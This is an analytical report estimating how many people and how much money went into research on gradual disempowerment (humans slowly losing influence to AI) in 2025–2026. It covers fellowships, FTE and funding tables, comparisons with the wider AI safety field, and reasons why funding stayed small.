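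GideonF posted this summary of an early draft on 30 July 2025 to get criticism. A finished paper would be better evidence of what the fellowship achieved.

### MATS after the first summer

It is unclear whether the paper's six authors stayed involved in the next round. MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, from mid-2025, gives a provisional list of 46 mentors for the following winter. None of the six is on it, but Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought are. Both had dealt with gradual disempowerment but also worked on other subjects, so a newcomer would have had to ask what they were willing to supervise.

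By autumn 2026 there was more choice. MATS divides its tracks into streams, each with its own mentors and research agenda, and two of the streams in MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* track named gradual disempowerment. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote the essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, led the one that was wholly about it. They suggested three projects in MATS's *Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine*:

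- A model of the intelligence curse with indicators that people can track, including signs that AI is replacing workers for good rather than pushing them into other jobs.
- Ways of sharing wealth that would last longer than a universal basic income.
- Technical work to prolong the "centaur period", when teams of people and AI still do better than AI alone.

Drago and Laine distrust cash payments because the intelligence curse would give governments little reason to continue them. They mention tying the payments to physical assets, such as data centres, as one alternative. Presumably a town that hosts a data centre has some leverage over the owner, who can't easily move it. But the town would need to be able to block the road or cut off the power without being stopped. If machines also did the policing, the arrangement might not last much longer than a basic income. Drago and Laine want fellows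 to ask whether any scheme can survive once human labour stops supporting the social contract, and why Norway has been so resilient.

The value of prolonging the centaur period, when people and AI together outperform AI alone, is also open to doubt. Douglas's list includes projects to make AI complement people, and a commenter asked why this would help if full automation arrived a bit later anyway. Douglas agreed that full automation was the likely end, but thought the centaur period was an especially good time to get useful work done. So the case for extending it depends on people using the extra time to fix something, not just staying employed a few years longer.

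Fellows in this stream meet each mentor for half an hour every week and must produce something for comment. Drago and Laine look for applicants with a strong background in economics, political theory, history or AI forecasting, roughly the mix of people Duvenaud hoped to attract.

Deger Turan's stream was based in London, with one to two hours of individual meetings a week. MATS's *Vehbi Deger Turan (Metaculus)* lists gradual disempowerment last of seven subjects, after others such as forecasting and formal verification, so a fellow could easily spend the whole programme on something else. Turan isn't interested in publishing papers himself, though he would support a fellow who was, so the results may be hard to find.

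A related stream in the track extends public choice theory, which uses economics to explain how voters and officials behave, to a world where machine minds compete with people. Its ideal candidate was someone like the economists Robin Hanson or David Friedman.

According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, the program planned to have 120 fellows and 100 mentors that summer, so a few streams are a small part of it. MATS offered fellows $15,000 for 12 weeks, plus housing, meals and travel, and raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for the round that starts in January 2027. About three quarters of fellows continue in a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

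The extension can matter more than the fellowship itself, because somebody who stays for another year after ten weeks on gradual disempowerment does about six times as much work on it as somebody who leaves. The autumn 2026 programme ran from 28 September to 4 December, so most of its output will probably appear in 2027.

### The fellowship on AI for human reasoning

The Future of Life Foundation, which is separate from the Future of Life Institute, ran the 12-week *FLF Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* from 14 July to 3 October 2025. It offered a stipend of $25,000 to $50,000 and a shared office in the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows were to design and build AI tools that help people understand complicated situations and coordinate. At the end they could present their work to possible funders, and the foundation was open to helping some of them start organisations.

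The foundation hoped that good enough tools would steer the world away from a future in which humans are "increasingly irrelevant". That is close to the paper's concern, but the fellowship is only adjacent to work on gradual disempowerment, because it aimed to improve reasoning about AI in general, including both gradual and acute risks. For example, a fellow could have built a tool that helps diplomats check each other's claims about military AI, which would be valuable even if companies never replaced workers with AI.

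Better reasoning also wouldn't restore anybody's bargaining power, so the tools would help most if people used them early, while they could still agree on rules and enforce them.

Oliver Sourbut of the foundation also offers a MATS stream. According to MATS's *Oliver Sourbut* page, it covers collective intelligence and the competence of institutions. It is adjacent to research on gradual disempowerment for the same reason.

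### A hundred applicants for each place in Cape Town

The Cooperative AI Research Fellowship invited newcomers to the subject more openly than most fellowships. The University of Cape Town's *Shape the future of AI safety and human cooperation* (2025) lists gradual disempowerment as one of the fellowship's focus areas, along with multi-agent safety and AI for human cooperation. AI Safety South Africa ran the fellowship in Cape Town from January to April 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation oversaw the research, and PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, helped with operations. Fellows received $3,000 a month, accommodation and flights.

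More than 1,000 people applied to the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship, and the organisers took ten. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* puts the full cost at about $20,500 per fellow, including a stipend that makes up 46% of it. When the organisers wrote that appeal, they had money for six fellows and wanted 12 to 15, so funding limited the number of places more than a lack of applicants did.

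The 1,000 applicants are hard to compare with Douglas's seven plans, because they were applying for three paid months with mentors from places like Google DeepMind and MIT, and the total isn't broken down by topic. Someone interested only in collusion between AI agents is counted the same as someone very interested in gradual disempowerment.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes some of the fellows' projects, none of them explicitly about gradual disempowerment. Oscar Duys and Joseph Low presented Habermolt, a tool for exploring whether AI agents can learn people's views and represent them faithfully when the agents deliberate. Their project is related to gradual disempowerment because people who rely on AI delegates keep their influence only if the delegates represent them properly. Omer Abead built a benchmark of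 whether agents know when to share private information, and Akash Kundu studied how similarity between agents can support cooperation.

The foundation names eight mentors, none of whom wrote the paper. A fellow who chose gradual disempowerment would probably have had good supervision on cooperation but less on their chosen subject.

PIBBSS scheduled a winter fellowship in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, also at $3,000 a month, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). PIBBSS recruits by discipline, such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology or philosophy, rather than by type of risk. That could suit an anthropologist with an idea about how cultures lose their independence, but she would still need a mentor who wanted to supervise it.

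### Part-time projects

SPAR asks for less commitment, and many of the people it accepts have no research experience. The organisers listed gradual disempowerment among the subjects they would accept in their call for mentors for spring 2026. SPAR then offered more than 130 projects, up from 46 a year earlier. Listing a subject takes little effort, though, and someone still has to propose a project on it. Mentors need only give 2 to 10 hours a week, so SPAR may be the most realistic way for a busy professor to try out the subject with a student.

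AI Safety Camp planned 27 projects for January to April 2026, with each participant working 10 hours a week. At least 25 of the projects were not labelled as work on gradual disempowerment. The closest one in the announcement was Ananthi Al Ramiah's, on how communities can influence the use of AI. She planned to study earlier campaigns, such as the one for car safety, and run survey experiments on which messages persuade people. Jonathan Kallay wanted to give consumers more leverage over AI companies, starting with scorecards of how well the companies serve the public. Both projects could strengthen people's influence as voters and customers, at least while companies still need customers.

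The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship, held from January to March 2026, included gradual disempowerment in its list of risks but warned, without saying which, that mentors might be hard to find for some of the risks. Gradual disempowerment is an obvious candidate because few people work on it and some of them already supervise fellows elsewhere.

### What fellows did next

Career records are patchy, and most cover whole programmes. PIBBSS's past fellows have gone to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and Harvard, among other places, but this doesn't show whether any of them work on gradual disempowerment. A MATS scholar who finished in autumn 2025 could have applied for the research post that ACS was advertising, which was almost the only one with gradual disempowerment in its title.

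Laine is the best-documented case of someone who did a fellowship and took up the subject. He did AI safety research, partly at MATS, before he and Drago founded Workshop Labs, which MATS counts among more than 30 initiatives started by its alumni. Workshop Labs has since joined Thinking Machines, an AI company, where both men are now technical staff. They may be able to build on a much larger scale there tools that complement workers, but they will also have to persuade the company that complementing workers is a better business than replacing them.

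## How much money and how many people moved

People did about 3.5 full-time equivalents (FTE) of direct work on gradual disempowerment in 2025, roughly two more than in 2024. At ordinary research salaries, that cost about half a million dollars. The FTE estimate could be off by almost a factor of two, because most of these people had other jobs and nobody published how they divided their time. The cost estimate could be off by almost a factor of three, because salaries are uncertain too.

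### Fellowships, workshops and part-time work

One FTE is one person working full time for a year, so a 12-week fellowship counts as 12/52, or 0.23. Events are easier to count in days. With 220 working days in a year, a one-day workshop with an illustrative 60 attendees counts as 60/220, or 0.27.

| Direct work in 2025 | Low (FTE) | High (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| ACS | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Duvenaud, Forethought and others outside ACS | 1.0 | 2.0 |
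| Fellowships | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Projects from Douglas's list | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Preparing workshop talks | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Attending workshops | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2.2 | 5.8 |

The low column includes only research, and the only fellowship it counts is the one documented MATS project. The high column assumes that two more fellows did similar projects, that all seven people who sent Douglas a plan then worked for 20 hours, that 22 speakers each prepared for a week, and that 60 people came to each of the two workshops. It also counts some time twice, because the organisers' work is already in the first two rows, and it includes time spent listening to talks, which is hardly research. So 3.5 is a better guess than the midpoint of 4.

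About ten named people did nearly all of this work, and possibly none of them did it full-time all year. Duvenaud's share is especially uncertain. Forethought's *Politics and power post-automation*, an interview from after the July workshop, says he had recently finished an extended sabbatical at Anthropic. If the sabbatical ran into 2025, his half-time estimate is too high, though his change of subject that year would be even clearer.

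The baseline for 2024 is probably between one and two FTE. ACS already had the argument and was turning it into a paper, the other authors were contributing, and a few people elsewhere were writing about slow loss of control using other terms. Subtracting the midpoint, 1.5, from 3.5 gives the increase of two.

### Adding adjacent work

Including adjacent work makes the total much larger and much less certain. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a count of AI safety organisations and their staff, lists eight full-time-equivalent staff at Forethought, three at the Meaning Alignment Institute and two at Formation Research. It also lists eleven people working on "multi-agent alignment", eight of them in computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group and three at the organisation Softmax.

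| Adjacent work in 2025 | Low (FTE) | High (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 5 | 8 |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | 2 | 3 |
| Formation Research | 1 | 2 |
| ACS, other research | 1 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, post-AGI posts | 1 | 2 |
| Studies of lock-in, chatbot use and the 1930 model | 1 | 3 |
| Multi-agent alignment groups | 0 | 11 |
| Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 11 | 38 |

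The low column leaves out the multi-agent groups because a project on how AI agents cooperate may be unrelated to human influence. It also leaves out three of Forethought's researchers, who may work on other subjects, such as the rights of digital minds. The high case in the last row is based on 20 fellows for 12 weeks.

Direct and adjacent work together come to between 13 and 44 FTE. Most of these people didn't move into this work in 2025. Forethought, the Meaning Alignment Institute and Conitzer's group all existed before the paper. McAleese dates Formation Research and Softmax to 2025, but Formation Research won its grant through a call that closed in October 2024. So a donor can't tell from a figure like 40 people "working on gradual disempowerment and related issues" how many of them were doing something else two years earlier.

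### What the work cost, and what SFF promised

ACS's advertised salaries started at $80,000. If a researcher costs $100,000 to $250,000 a year including overheads, direct work on gradual disempowerment in 2025 cost between $220,000 and $1.45 million. At $150,000 each, 3.5 people cost $525,000. On the same assumptions, adjacent work cost between $1 million and $10 million.

Forethought's budget provides a rough check on the adjacent figure. According to its launch post, *Forethought*, the group had money until about March 2026 from two wealthy donors and wanted another $1 million to $2 million to hire more researchers and extend its funding to two years. That suggests a yearly budget of around $1 million to $2 million, which is plausible for eight researchers. SFF's $103,000 for Forethought was small compared with what the two private donors must have given, so the public lists show little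 of the funding.

Much of the half million is existing salary for time that people redirected to this work, rather than new funding. Duvenaud's university would have paid him whatever he studied, and workshop speakers mostly prepared their talks during time that someone else was paying for.

New philanthropic money is easier to follow for ACS than for anyone else. If one of its seven researchers worked on gradual disempowerment, the subject's share of a general support grant would be 14%. If two of five did, it would be 40%. Applying these shares to SFF's 2025 recommendation gives:

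| Stage | Amount for ACS | Share for gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Paid early as a speculation grant | $30,000 | $4,000 to $12,000 |
| Recommended without a matching condition | $370,000 | $53,000 to $148,000 |
| Matching pledge | $306,000 | $0 to $122,000 |

The only payment that SFF's list confirms therefore contributed at most $12,000 to work on gradual disempowerment. The rest of the money, if it arrived, mostly paid for work in 2026. None of these sums should be added to the $525,000, which is the cost of work in 2025 whoever paid for it, because that would mix 2025 salaries with money for 2026.

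### Compared with the whole field

The funders in Manifund's table gave about $566 million to AI safety in 2025, but that figure is probably a bit high because the $409 million for Coefficient Giving includes everything from two of its funds, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2025 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $351 million. This may leave out some AI policy grants, so it isn't strictly comparable with the $409 million.

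The table also counts SFF's full $35 million, although *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which classified recipients based on their websites, attributes about 86% of the money to AI. These two corrections lower the total to about $500 million. But the table omits the Future of Life Institute, which listed $7.08 million in grants for 2025, and any grants that funders don't publish. A fair range is $500 million to $570 million.

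Direct work on gradual disempowerment cost about 0.1% of that, and at most 0.3% using the high estimate. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes commitments of at least 20 times the high estimate to a single technical research organisation, though they probably cover several years.

McAleese counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The share working directly on gradual disempowerment was about 0.3% (range 0.2% to 0.5%). When a reader asked whether his count covered risks such as gradual disempowerment, McAleese answered that the technical organisations covered a range of risks, including misalignment and misuse, but didn't mention gradual disempowerment.

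The 80,000 Hours estimate of about 1,000 people working on alignment and control is not an independent check, because its note cites McAleese. It also seems to misdescribe his total of 1,100, which includes 50 people at the European AI Office and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. Few of those 70 research alignment or control. By his count, the number of people who research either is closer to 600.

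McAleese used an AI research tool to find organisations, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that his group had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, not ten, and that the list missed many Chinese groups. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people listed there did relevant work. If the field is twice the size McAleese estimated, the share for gradual disempowerment falls to about 0.15%, but it is very small either way.

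The headcount includes 40 people at Anthropic and 75 at the UK AI Security Institute, whose salaries don't come from philanthropy, while the funding total includes computing costs and multi-year grants. The two percentages therefore don't show that gradual disempowerment researchers cost unusually little.

### Which assumptions matter most

The total depends far more on where the line between direct and adjacent work is drawn than on anything else. Counting all of Forethought as direct would raise it from 3.5 FTE to about 11. Finding one unknown full-time researcher would raise it to 4.5, and if Duvenaud spent a fifth of his year on the subject instead of half, it would fall to 3.2. Another 100 people at a one-day workshop would add less than half an FTE, nearly all of it spent listening.

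The funding estimate for 3.5 FTE ranges from $350,000 to $875,000, depending on the cost per person. A single missing grant could change it by more. Manifund counted 232 grants in Coefficient Giving's two funds for 2025, which puts the average at about $1.8 million. One average grant for gradual disempowerment would exceed the high estimate for everyone's work on it that year. Coefficient's public database is also incomplete and leaves out a $160 million grant that Coefficient announced in 2026. A large direct grant in 2025 would probably have led to job adverts, a named programme or papers by now, and there is little sign of any of these outside ACS. Still, missing such a grant is the most likely way for the estimate to be badly wrong.

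### A real shift, a new name or more attention?

Some evidence supports the view that resources really shifted. Duvenaud made civilizational alignment his main subject, ACS advertised a post, and SFF's Freedom Track gave ACS a far larger share of its money than the year before. Staffing also grew from about 1.5 FTE to 3.5 in a year, much faster than in the field as a whole.

But work on gradual disempowerment started from a very small base. McAleese estimates that technical staff grow by about 21% a year and non-technical staff by about 30%, so the AI safety field added roughly 220 FTE in the year to 2025. The two extra people on gradual disempowerment were about 1% of that. Coefficient more than doubled its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, so a subject's funding could grow substantially that year and still shrink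 as a share of the total.

The evidence that people renamed existing work is strongest for adjacent work. Studies of lock-in and machine-written text were under way before the paper, and hardly anyone in the adjacent table joined because of it. Renaming may also explain up to half of the direct work, the part that people were already doing in 2024, but it can't explain the rest, because the direct total roughly doubled even when we counted the 2024 work by its content rather than its label.

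People also disagree about whether gradual disempowerment is a separate subject. Duvenaud has suggested that it may be a subset or an extension of the alignment problem. If so, a researcher who moves from ordinary alignment to gradual disempowerment has changed projects within one field, and it matters less which of the two a grant names. The distinction still matters to a donor who wants to fund research on taxes, voting or culture, because a typical alignment grant won't pay for it.

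Attention grew much more clearly than resources did. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Duvenaud, Wiblin said the paper had drawn many reactions, including from people who thought it had identified an underrated problem. CBS News told a general audience in October 2026 that the time to prepare was now, and quoted a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem". *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* includes gradual disempowerment in an illustrative list of 16 causes and argues that spreading people and money more widely across the list would do more good, which implies that this hadn't happened yet.

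The careers charity 80,000 Hours first published its profile of gradual disempowerment in April 2025, less than three months after the paper. It marks the profile "exploratory", and says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are and that nobody knows which interventions would be best. It mainly recommends more research, ideally by people with a background in a subject such as history, economics or sociology as well as AI. It expects policy jobs to become important later, once people understand the problem better.

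Of the four organisations listed in the 80,000 Hours profile, only ACS is known to have advertised a post on gradual disempowerment, and Coefficient Giving is mainly a funder, so the list doesn't show that the field has four centres. Coefficient Giving is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, according to a footnote in the profile, so the two aren't wholly independent judges of what deserves attention.

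80,000 Hours now lists gradual disempowerment under "Emerging priorities", alongside space governance and the moral status of digital minds, and lists extreme power concentration under "Core problems". According to its career guide, only tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power, and the problem is far more neglected than alignment. By this report's estimates, several times fewer people work directly on gradual disempowerment.

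The totals are most consistent with growing attention to the problem. Two more researchers is a real change for a subject that had one or two, but most people who read the paper, invited its authors to speak or added the problem to a list continued their existing work.

### Why so little money?

A small budget could mean that funders overlooked the subject, that too few people were ready to use the money, or that funders doubted the available projects were worth funding. A donor can fix the first problem by giving money, but fixing the second takes years of training and hiring, and the third may be a reason to give elsewhere.

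Ignorance is the least likely explanation, at least within AI safety. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy when he gave the keynote at the July workshop, so the largest funder had an employee who knew the argument very well. But people can know about a problem and still leave it to others. Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* describes a "shell game", which one commenter summarised as specialists in one part of society assuming that another part will solve the problem. An economist might expect governments to share out the wealth from AI, while a political scientist expects the economy to keep workers valuable enough to have a say. Each makes a reasonable assumption about a subject they know less well, and nobody checks whether both can be true.

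Another commenter on the same post gave a more mundane explanation: researchers have limited time, a lot to read and their own views of what matters. This seems right for many of them, but it's hard to distinguish from a shell game by looking at budgets, because the subject gets no money in either case.

A shortage of people explains more. Douglas had more projects than he had time for, Duvenaud called the subject much less "shovel-ready", and SFF's simulated extra round gave ACS a smaller share than the real one. Coefficient says that AI safety as a whole has "more promising projects than there are people to work on them", and that its own main limit is staff time. It can approve grants very fast when it trusts the applicant. It approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, 12 days after their first conversation. A well-known economist's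 plan for an institute on gradual disempowerment might also be approved quickly, but nobody seems to have made such a proposal.

Duvenaud has also pointed out that gradual disempowerment and ordinary alignment may not require many of the same skills. If so, hiring a historian to work on gradual disempowerment takes nobody away from alignment, and competition for staff can't fully explain why the field is small. A bigger obstacle is that AI safety funders mostly know machine learning researchers, and most historians don't know these funders exist.

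Small grants for newcomers also became harder to get in 2025. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund gave around $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants, but its public database shows only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million in total. People with half-formed projects and no institution needed this kind of funder most. BlueDot Impact has since taken on part of the role, making more than 1,200 grants by November 2026. These averaged about $7,000, enough for roughly a month of exploratory work, but BlueDot also offers grants of up to $200,000 for people changing careers.

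No funder appears to have said publicly that it turned down gradual disempowerment projects because they weren't good enough. Coefficient comes closest, saying in general terms that it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. It also has a team working out what to do if transformative AI arrives within a few years, and a funder planning for that may well prioritize sudden dangers over slow ones.

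Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a reason for doing so. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup is visible, it may be too late to resist, and powerful AI systems or people will be pushing hard to bring it about. Davidson asks whether people could deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge. He also thinks handing decisions to an aligned AI could be very good, since people are selfish and often incompetent.

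The first point is a serious argument for spending less now, but it depends on the process being slow and on people keeping enough influence to respond when the problems become obvious. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people will keep that influence. The 80,000 Hours career guide calls "gradual" a bit of a misnomer because the change could happen pretty fast, which would make waiting for clear signs much riskier.

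Some newer funders invite work close to gradual disempowerment, but their commitments can't be counted as funding for it until they support someone working on the subject. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, whose areas include power concentration and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026, includes governance after AGI in its main focus but had published no grants by November.

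A shortage of people who can lead projects probably explains most of the small budget, with doubt about the projects second. A funder could have tested this in 2025 with a call for proposals offering $1 million for direct work, about 0.2% of the field's total, but none is known to have done so. More good proposals than the funder could pay for would have shown that the subject was short of money. A handful of applications would have suggested a shortage of people, and many weak ones would have supported the doubts about the projects.
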